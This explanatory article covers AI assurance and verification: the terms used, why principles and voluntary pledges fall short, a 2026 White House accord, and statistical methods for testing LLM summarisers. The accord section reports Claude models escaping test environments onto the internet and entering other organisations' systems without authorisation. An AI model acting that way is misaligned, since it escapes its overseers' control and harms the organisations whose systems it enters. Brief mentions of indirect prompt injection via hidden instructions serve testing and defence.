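# Trust through verification in AI governance: independent testing, assurance pilots and the limits of declared principles

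## What does it mean to base trust in AI on verification?

AI governance is the laws, institutions, policies and norms through which governments and companies decide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with a problem older than AI, which is that the maker of a product knows far more about it than the people who depend on it. A hospital that buys a program to summarise patient records cannot see how the developer trained it, and the patient sees even less. Verification is one way to narrow that gap. Someone makes a claim about the system, a tester gathers evidence on whether the claim is true, and the people who rely on the system use that evidence to decide how much to trust it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) calls this aim justified trust.

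NHS England, which runs England's public health service, has a record summariser called Safe Summarisation. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, lists the project in its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort*. The tool will use large language models, the kind of AI that writes text, to turn clinical notes from several sources into one account of a patient's hospital stay, and a patient could die if that account left out an allergy.

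### Principles, rules and evidence

A government that wants AI tools to deserve trust can declare principles. The UK set out five in a 2023 white paper: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. Each principle describes an outcome but not how to achieve it, so the same list can serve hospitals, banks and schools. But a hospital cannot tell from the list whether a developer has acted on the principles or only endorsed them.

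Prescriptive rules set developers' duties in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, developers of systems listed as high-risk must meet requirements on risk management, data governance and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It kept these duties but delayed them by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Anyone can read what such rules require of a developer. But lawmakers have to know beforehand which practices make a system safe, and a developer can follow every one of them and still release a poor summariser.

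Basing trust in AI on verification means requiring evidence that a system performs as claimed. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, argues that those who release AI systems should have to provide this evidence throughout the system's life. In its purest form, the approach sets no standard of its own. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework from 2022, lets companies demonstrate claims about their systems without defining what is ethical. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, a think tank's explainer, includes the warning that using the framework does not guarantee a safe system. The weakness of this approach is that a developer could choose to prove a claim that is true but trivial, such as that its system writes short summaries.

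Most real schemes therefore mix the three. According to the UK government, assurance shows how a system can achieve what the principles set out. AI Verify moves from principles to tests in steps. For the principle of explainability, one criterion is that the developer uses methods that help people see what drives the output. The test calculates how much each input feature contributed, and the metric is the list of those contributions. The last step should be a threshold, but the first version had none, so a test could produce a number without showing whether the system passed.

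Rules need verification too, since someone has to check whether a developer has met them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable general models, but insist that audits complement regulation and cannot work without meaningful standards to check against. Verification can also become a rule itself. NTIA considered both voluntary certification, which would help buyers compare products, and mandatory certification before release, which amounts to a licence. Several companies and researchers objected to the mandatory version because it would favour large firms that can afford the process.

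If evidence about the tool is missing, a hospital relying on principles alone still has the developer's promise, and one relying on rules alone still knows which duties the developer owes. A hospital that bases its trust on verification does not yet have a reason to trust the tool.

### The terms, applied to one tool

AI assurance, the broadest term, means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system or its maker deserves trust. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. Most of the narrower terms come from product standards, and the usual reference for them is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies.

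Testing uses a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of a thing. For example, two doctors might compare 300 AI-written summaries with the original notes and count the invented statements. In an audit, a checker gathers information and judges it against requirements fixed in advance, for instance that the developer logs every error a doctor reports. Conformity assessment is the whole procedure for demonstrating that a product meets stated requirements, and the product can fail it. ISO/IEC call the resulting statement of conformity a declaration if the developer issues it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is formal recognition that a tester or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, so it can apply to the body that certified the summariser but not to the summariser itself.

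ISO/IEC also separate verification from validation, a distinction that AI policy tends to blur. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Under these definitions, the claim "The tool invented 15 statements in 1,000 sentences last March" can be verified. The hospital cares about the claim "The tool will be safe on the cardiac ward next winter", which can only be validated.

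A testbed is a facility or programme in which people try a system under realistic but controlled conditions, such as a ward where doctors receive the summaries but still read the full notes. In the AI Act's definitions as they stood before the July 2026 amendments (European Commission, *Article 3*), the nearest term is "testing in real-world conditions". This means temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation, and it does not count as putting the system on the market. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator also supervises the trial for a limited time under an agreed plan. Safe Summarisation entered a sandbox called the AI Airlock, whose second phase began in April 2025 and included seven technologies. The sandbox is meant to find out how AI medical devices perform against current regulation and where the regulation should change, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in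 healthcare* (2026). Acceptance into the sandbox does not certify a device.

Different parties can carry out any of these checks. The developer carries out a first-party check itself. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as the hospital or, in ISO/IEC's scheme, a consumer group or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party check comes from someone who neither built the tool nor uses it. An outside consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party check.

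Checks also differ in what they examine. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed separate audits of the model, the application and the organisation. A model audit examines the language model before anyone adapts it to a task, including its performance, its handling of unexpected input, its truthfulness and how easily an attacker could extract its training data. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a summariser, and continues after release. A governance audit examines the company's procedures, its quality management and who is accountable for failures.

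Checking one part of an AI deployment does not replace checking the others. An excellent model produces bad summaries if the surrounding software gives it only half the notes, and a summariser that works in June may not work in July if engineers can change it without review. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one part and treat the result as a judgement on the whole. They add that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model as well.

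### From a passed test to warranted trust

A passed test gives the hospital grounds to trust the summariser only if six conditions are all met. The claim must be precise, the test must measure what the claim is about, the tester must be competent and independent, the results must be reported honestly, the system must not have changed since the test, and failure must have a consequence.

Basing trust in AI on verification requires claims that can be tested, such as a measured error rate, rather than a general statement that a tool is safe. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an example by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from experiments with AI-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the source, at a rate of 1.47%, and omissions at 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations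 serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. That is roughly 190 invented sentences, more than 80 of them serious. A developer who promised only a low hallucination rate would not have covered omissions, which were more common.

Even a precise claim has to be tested with the right measure. In April 2025 eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital scored 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written by a doctor and which by a language model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the total scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness did not differ, with a median of 14 out of 15 for both. Yet both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor had written it and only 85.3% when the model had, and both rejected nine of the model's summaries outright. The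 model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences offset each other in the total, so a hospital that looked only at the total score would have missed them.

Figures measured elsewhere may not apply either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, which found that only two tested the system on data from institutions or populations not used in its development. Reported hallucination rates in this literature range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

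A tester needs both skill and access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what a tester may need to see, depending on the service: the tool's intended limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the record of changes and the management documents. Firms often hesitate to share these. People also disagree about whether a tester paid by the developer can be independent.

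Verification also depends on how results are reported. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information about frontier models rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Their remedy includes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much the auditor took on trust, and readers of an audit report need to know which level applies. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception by it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

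Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. Mökander and colleagues make a similar point against "snapshot" audits and want some continuous monitoring after release. Under a long-standing procedure that ISO/IEC call surveillance, the certifier repeats the checks to keep the certificate valid. EU law defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the developer of the summariser swaps the underlying model for a newer one, the hospital holds a certificate for a tool it no longer uses. One way to address this is to agree on permitted changes beforehand. The makers of Octopath, an adaptive diagnostic device, joined the AI Airlock partly to explore such a plan.

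Finally, failing a test must have consequences. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a legal guarantee. Even without a court, a hospital can refuse to buy a tool that fails, or an insurer can refuse to cover it. If nobody imposes any consequences, the developer can shelve the report and sell the tool anyway.

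### What a pass is worth

With every link intact, a pass is still only evidence, and its strength depends mostly on how often unsafe systems pass. Take 1,000 summarisers, of which 700 are safe and 300 are not (the figures are invented). Suppose that safe ones pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 40% of the time. Then 665 safe and 120 unsafe tools pass, 785 in all, and the chance that a passing tool is safe is

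(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) ≈ 0.85.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The pass has moved the hospital from 70% to about 85%, which leaves roughly one certified tool in seven unsafe. The picture changes with the pass rate of the unsafe tools:

| Unsafe tools that pass | Number, out of 300 | Chance that a passing tool is safe |
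|---|---|---|
| 95% | 285 | 70% |
| 40% | 120 | 85% |
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 3 | 99.6% |

In the top row, safe and unsafe tools pass equally often, so the certificate carries no information. Passing more of the safe tools hardly helps. If all 700 passed and the unsafe ones still passed 40% of the time, the chance that a tool that passed was safe would still be about 85%. The share of tools that are safe before testing matters much more. If only 300 of the 1,000 were safe, the hospital could be about 50% sure of a tool that passed the 40% test, and about 80% sure of one that passed the 10% test. For a new kind of system, nobody knows that share with much confidence.

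Retakes make a pass weaker evidence of safety, even if nobody falsifies a result. If every developer can take the test that unsafe tools pass 40% of the time up to three times, and only passes are published, nearly all the safe tools will pass, but so will 78% of the unsafe ones, assuming the attempts are independent. A tool with a published pass then has about a 75% chance of being safe.

A certificate's value depends on how often unsafe tools fail the test, and outsiders can inspect the record of failures. Suppose 1,000 tools apply for certification, 300 of them are unsafe, and the certifier rejects 5%. Even if all 50 rejected tools were unsafe, the other 250 unsafe tools passed, so a certified tool has at most a 74% chance of being safe, however sophisticated the test. The pass rate of unsafe tools is harder to observe, because nobody has a list of them. A certifier can estimate it by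 building summarisers with planted errors, testing them alongside the real ones, and publishing how many passed.

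## Why are declared principles and voluntary pledges not enough?

In the late 2010s governments, companies and campaign groups published dozens of lists of principles for AI. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) surveyed them. The publishers ranged from Deutsche Telekom and Dubai's smart-city office to UNI Global, a federation of trade unions. The lists converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But they differed on what each principle meant and how to put it into practice.

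### Why principles work better in medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 AI ethics initiatives and argued that their agreement on principles similar to those of medical ethics was less promising than it looked. Medicine's principles do influence how doctors behave, but on this view they work because of the profession and institutions around them, and AI development lacks these in four respects.

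Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A private company that develops AI owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. If a principle such as fairness costs money, the company has no equivalent duty to put the people its AI affects ahead of its shareholders.

Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, partly by learning from atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers have no comparable shared history. They come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems harm, and a failure can rarely be traced to one person's decision.

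Then somebody has to turn the principle into a requirement that engineers can build. One developer might take fairness in the hospital summariser to mean that the tool must omit no more details for one ethnic group than for another, while a second might take it to mean that the tool must ignore ethnicity. Both can sign the same declaration and build different products. Mittelstadt argues that agreement on the principle doesn't support either reading, and that each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. Doctors have ethics committees, professional boards and precedents to help with such questions, while AI developers mostly settle them alone.

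Finally, the medical profession can punish misconduct, for example through licensing. Without such sanctions, AI developers are held to their principles mainly by reputation and conscience. Reputation matters only while the public remembers, and an employee who puts the public before the company may face serious personal consequences. Mittelstadt adds that declarations can do harm by giving policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation.

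The contrast with medicine may seem too sharp, since hospitals have budgets and drug companies have shareholders. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops both from putting profit before patients. But then medical principles would not guarantee much on their own either. The argument shows that principles need institutions to enforce them, not that they are useless. Part of it is also out of date, because the EU AI Act now gives some developers legal duties that did not exist in 2019.

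### From principles to claims that others can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers provide some of what principles and pledges lack by making testable claims, which verification depends on. A developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and is trustworthy in this sense if it routinely provides enough. For example, a promise to respect privacy could become the claim that a tool for summarising patients' notes deletes them within 24 hours. An auditor with access to the deletion records could check whether that claim is false.

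Checkable claims help with two of the gaps that Mittelstadt identified. Writing one forces the developer to choose one reading of the principle, and a refuted claim gives a regulator or customer something to act on. But a checkable claim does not give the developer a duty to the patient. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* states that verifiable claims are not sufficient, and that the existence and enforcement of laws matter greatly.

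Principles are still useful for deciding which claims to check. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the criticism that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but propose that a company's internal auditors use them as criteria until better standards exist. Before release, the auditors consider how the product could fail each declared principle, then analyse those risks. For the summariser, they might test fairness by measuring whether it omits more from the records of patients who speak through an interpreter. A developer that has publicly declared fairness will find it harder to justify proving only that its summaries are short. But an internal audit is still a first-party check, so the hospital has to trust the company to report it honestly.

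### Does a code of ethics change developers' decisions?

Principles might also work more directly, by changing how software developers behave. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They randomly assigned 78 participants to read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and told them that the company's culture was built on it. The other 90 read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

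Participants then faced 11 dilemmas, mostly drawn from real discussions among programmers, on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. There was no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, among students or professionals, even after excluding the two students who had barely looked at the code.

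One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that detected official tests and lowered emissions only during those tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

I would not read this as proof that codes do nothing, and the design gives several reasons for caution.

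Because the groups were so small, the rough 95% confidence interval for the code's effect in the Volkswagen dilemma is wide, running from a 13-percentage-point decrease in the share of willing professionals to a 24-point increase. The comparison group had also heard an appeal to ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that appeal. Participants reported what they would do, which can differ from what they do at work. In other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, while others found no effect.

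The difference was clearer when students were grouped by whether they mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 who did would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, so those 19 may simply have been more careful people. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's view that professions learn from their failures.

### What companies disclosed about their 2023 pledges

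Corporate pledges might work better than a code of ethics that one developer reads once, because a company can back a pledge with staff and money. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers set during training.

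In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

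The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17% and 23%, because their text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points while their results table gives it full marks. Average scores were 34% for rewarding reports of flaws and 35% for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitment, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

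The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and automatically got full scores. Without those automatic points, the overall average falls to about 50%.

These figures measure what the companies disclosed, which can make their conduct look better or worse than it was. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and a company may have good reasons to keep the details of its security secret. A company with good practices can therefore score zero. A score can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also do not measure the effect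 of the pledges, because some companies might have done the same without signing.

The study is stronger evidence about the design of the pledges. More than a year after most companies had signed, researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents often could not tell whether a company had kept its pledges. Some of the wording made compliance nearly impossible to judge, since nobody had specified what would count as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, fit each company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports. They point to a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside its actions, though such a page does not prove that the company met them.

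### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. (On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

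Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, should set up four layers of control. The table separates what an outsider with some access could readily establish from what they would need an agreed standard to judge.

| Layer | Readily checked | Needs an agreed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Whether monitoring exists for each named risk | How much danger the monitoring must catch |
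| An internal team that checks the controls | Whether the team exists and whom it reports to | Whether it has fixed problems adequately |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company has appointed one | Whether the auditor is independent and competent, and whether the controls work |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work | Whether the committee exists and who sits on it | Whether its members are independent and its oversight is effective |

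Most of the easy checks only confirm that a team, an auditor or a committee exists. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures, so there is little room to define what makes an auditor independent, what qualifications the auditor needs or what result counts as a failure. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings produce the missing definitions, the companies will have written the criteria for their own audits.

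One part of the accord does concern an outcome, that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A single intrusion shows that a company has failed. Mascellino connects this to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing. But a public count of such incidents depends heavily on companies reporting them, so a company that did not disclose its incidents could look safer than one that did.

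The accord still makes one important improvement on the 2023 commitments by calling for an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work. The earlier commitments included outside red-teaming but no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their promises. However, the auditor reports to the board committee. Unless the company also publishes the findings, the audit gives a hospital choosing between two models no more information than the pledge did.

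The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order from June 2026 likewise only encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*).

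### Can anyone enforce a voluntary pledge?

A public pledge puts a company on record, so breaking it can have consequences even if no AI law requires the pledge. Customers and employees can leave a company that breaks its word. A hospital can write the developer's pledge into the purchase contract, so that breaking it becomes a breach of contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about a safety audit could count as deception.

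All of these routes require somebody to discover and show that the company broke its pledge, so precise wording and outside checks matter most here. If a signatory falsely announced that an external auditor had tested its controls, a journalist or regulator could disprove this with a few documents. It would be harder to challenge a signatory that hired a friendly consultant for a narrow review and called the result independent assurance, because a customer would first have to establish what "independent" meant.

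## How is an AI application tested, step by step?

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that leads the country's digital policy, has published a voluntary method for testing products built on language models, such as the hospital summariser. Under its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the tester identifies the risks, sets pass marks, runs the tests and analyses the results before the product goes into use. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report by IMDA's subsidiary AI Verify Foundation on trials with real applications, divides the design of a test into four choices: the risks to test, the metric for each risk, the data to feed in, and the grader that scores the output.

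### From risks to metrics

IMDA advises testers to list the ways people will use the product, check which of five common risks apply, and concentrate on those that could cause serious harm or legal trouble. The table applies the five risks to the summariser.

| Risk | Possible failure in the summariser | Possible metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It invents a diagnosis or omits an allergy | Share of claims that are correct; share of important facts included |
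| Bias in decision making | It omits more for patients who speak through an interpreter | Difference in omissions between groups |
| Undesirable content | It describes a patient in demeaning terms | Share of summaries with such content |
| Data leakage | It includes another patient's details | Share of summaries with details from the wrong record |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | It obeys an instruction hidden in a referral letter | Share of planted instructions that it follows |

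IMDA's example is a medical chatbot that hospital staff can also use to summarise patients' histories. Inaccuracy is the main risk because the chatbot could leave out key information or invent a condition. IMDA treats data leakage and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns because only staff use the tool, though it still advises a small test of minor risks. That ranking may understate these risks if the tool summarises letters from outside the hospital, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a document, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

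To measure accuracy, the tester can break each summary into short claims and compare them with a list of facts that a good summary would contain. Precision is the share of the tool's claims that are correct. Completeness is the share of the listed facts that the summary includes. If doctors list 20 facts and the tool makes 16 claims, of which 15 are correct and on the list, its precision is 15/16, or 94%, and its completeness is 15/20, or 75%. The tester needs both measures because a tool that wrote one safe sentence per patient could reach 100% precision while omitting most of the facts.

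Testers often have no reference summary to compare with, but they can still check grounding, which means checking whether the notes support every claim in the summary. Completeness is harder to check without a reference, because someone has to decide which facts in the notes are important. One automated method uses a language model to pick out key items from the notes and write questions about them, then counts how many a model can answer from the summary alone. A tool that copied the notes word for word would get full marks for both grounding and completeness, so IMDA suggests measuring length as well. Grounding checks also can't reveal errors in the notes themselves, so a summary that repeats a wrong dose recorded by a nurse would still pass.

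Simpler metrics count the words that two summaries share. They give low scores to harmless paraphrases and can miss dangerous differences, such as the one word that separates "allergic to penicillin" from "not allergic to penicillin". The developers of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, therefore used word overlap only to check legal phrasing. They checked facts with a separate metric and also had people review the summaries.

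### Test data and graders

AI Verify Foundation describes four sources of test data. One is a benchmark, a standard set of prompts with reference answers or grading criteria. Benchmarks suit general risks such as toxic content, but a public benchmark will not contain this hospital's abbreviations or its mix of patients. To test accuracy, the hospital needs data specific to its own use, such as past records that doctors have already summarised. Changi General Hospital in Singapore used historical data this way to test a tool that summarises medical reports.

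Testers also use simulation to add invented cases that past records may lack. They could delete a blood result, or enter two different doses for the same drug, and see how the tool responds. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody thought to include in a fixed test set. Their success rate does not estimate how often the tool fails in ordinary use, because they choose inputs likely to make it fail.

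IMDA recommends involving subject experts and using data that resemble the real task, so a tool for medical documents should be tested on clinical notes rather than multiple-choice questions. It suggests a minimum of 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one.

A person or a program then has to grade the outputs. Human experts are the usual gold standard. For example, a doctor may notice that a summary is accurate but misleading. But experts are too slow to grade every output in a large test, and they disagree on subjective questions.

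Fixed rules take little computing power and give the same result every time. A short program could check whether every drug in the notes appears in the summary. But it would wrongly report an omission whenever the notes used "paracetamol" and the summary used "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug.

An LLM judge, a language model with instructions on how to grade, can recognise paraphrases and grade thousands of summaries. LLM judges were the most common graders in the trials that AI Verify Foundation describes. IMDA warns that their verdicts can change from one run to the next, favour longer outputs, and reflect the same weaknesses as the tool they are grading. If the summariser and the judge both misread an abbreviation, the judge will approve the mistake.

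Developers can also train a smaller model for one grading task, such as spotting claims that the source does not support. Such a model is more consistent than a general-purpose judge, but it needs suitable training data and may not work for other tasks. IMDA advises using automated graders to supplement experts, who should check a sample of the grades.

### What score is good enough?

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a hallucination matters less in a poetry app than in a medical one. Each organisation has to choose its own thresholds. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends hard gates, which an application must pass however well it performs elsewhere. The hospital might decide that the summariser fails if it omits even one life-threatening allergy.

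If no absolute limit is obvious, the organisation can compare the product with a rival, an earlier version, the underlying model or the people who did the job before. The hospital could require that the tool omit important facts no more often than its doctors do. It would have to measure the doctors' omissions too, preferably with graders who don't know whether a doctor or the tool wrote each summary.

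Organisations should set thresholds before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. IMDA allows later changes if the organisation has evidence for them and documents them. A developer can still choose a lenient threshold at the start, so a hospital told that an application passed also needs to know the threshold and the reasons for it.

An average can hide the failures that matter most. IMDA warns that a product with 99% accuracy may make critical errors in the other 1%. Suppose the summariser fails on 6 of 300 records, for an overall score of 98%. If all six failures are among the 20 records of kidney patients, it fails those patients 30% of the time. IMDA therefore recommends breaking results down by topic and group, and reading the individual failures. Litmus, a service that Singapore's government uses to test its own applications, has a default pass mark of 95% safe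 responses, but even one failure on a high-stakes matter calls for investigation.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the hospital tests 300 summaries and finds no dangerous error. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A tool with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. The 1% figure is called the 95% upper bound. When a tool passes every test, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Over a million uses, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 dangerous summaries. The true number could be zero, but 300 clean results cannot rule out 10,000.

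| Tests, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

IMDA's suggested minimum of 100–200 prompts can therefore expose common faults but not rare ones. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 given in a Starter Kit footnote. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is about 63%. The higher figure strengthens IMDA's conclusion that brute force is impractical for rare failures and that testers should also use red-teaming and simulation.

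The calculation depends above all on the test cases resembling real use. If the hospital tests tidy records and the tool then meets messy ones, the 1% bound applies only to tidy records, however many of them the hospital used. (Whether test scores forecast performance in real use is a question for experiments, not arithmetic.)

The tests must also be independent. Running the tool ten times on each of 30 patients' records gives 300 results, but if the tool handles each record much the same way every time, those results provide little more information than 30 tests, and the bound is closer to 9.5%. IMDA recommends repeated runs because outputs vary. Repeated runs measure consistency, but they do not replace tests on new patients' records.

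The calculation also assumes that the developer has not adjusted the tool to pass these particular cases and that the grader catches every failure. For hard gates, IMDA tells developers to fix the failures and retest until none remain. This is a sensible way to remove known faults, but a clean score on the same prompts then no longer sets an upper bound on the failure rate for new ones.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

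Suppose an LLM judge flags 8% of the summaries as bad. By comparing its verdicts with those of doctors, the hospital has found that the judge catches 80% of bad summaries, its sensitivity, and clears 95% of good ones, its specificity. If θ is the true share of bad summaries, the flags consist of the bad summaries it catches plus the good ones it wrongly flags:

0.08 = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

θ = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 0.04.

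The true failure rate is about 4%, half the rate at which the judge flags summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 40 are bad. The judge correctly flags 32 of them and misses 8, and it wrongly flags 48 of the 960 good ones, so 60% of its flags are false alarms. The correction fixes the estimated failure rate but does not identify the eight bad summaries the judge missed, so doctors should read a sample of unflagged summaries as well as the flagged ones.

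The formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in the same way. In practice nobody knows a judge's exact error rates, so testers have to estimate them from a calibration set, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes as a set of outputs already labelled correctly, usually by people.

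Small errors in those estimates can greatly change the calculated failure rate when failures are rare. If the judge clears 93% of good summaries, the same 8% flag rate implies a true failure rate of 1.4%. If it clears 97%, the failure rate is 6.5%. If a hospital based the 95% figure on only 100 good summaries, the 95% confidence interval would be about 89% to 98%, and that uncertainty alone would leave the failure rate anywhere between zero and about 8%. With 1,000 good summaries, the range for the failure rate narrows to roughly 2% to 6%.

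Weak judges make this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, 0.75 here, is small. The denominator is zero for a judge that guesses at random, so the formula gives no answer.

Reusing a calibration on another model also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. Suppose the developer switches to a model whose errors are subtler, so the judge catches only half of them. If the judge still flags 8%, the true failure rate is now 6.7%, but a hospital using the old calibration would report 4%.

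Researchers face the same problem outside medicine. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated classifier to find similar points in different reviews of the same scientific paper. In calibration, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. The researchers then applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of these came from two human reviewers, a type of pair that was not in the calibration set. The researchers called the assumption that the rates would carry over "plausible but untested".

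Finding no failures is also weaker evidence when the judge can miss some. This judge misses a fifth of failures, so if it screens 300 summaries and doctors check all those it flags and find no real failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2% instead of 1%.

### Looking inside the application

All these tests examine the summariser only from the outside. Inside, it may have a retriever that fetches the relevant notes, a language model that writes the summary, and filters that screen what goes in and comes out. AI Verify Foundation points out that connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places where something can go wrong. If a summary omits an allergy, the retriever may have failed to fetch the note, or the model may have received the note and left the allergy out. The developer would fix the search in the first case and the model's instructions in the second,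 but cannot tell from the output alone which fix is needed.

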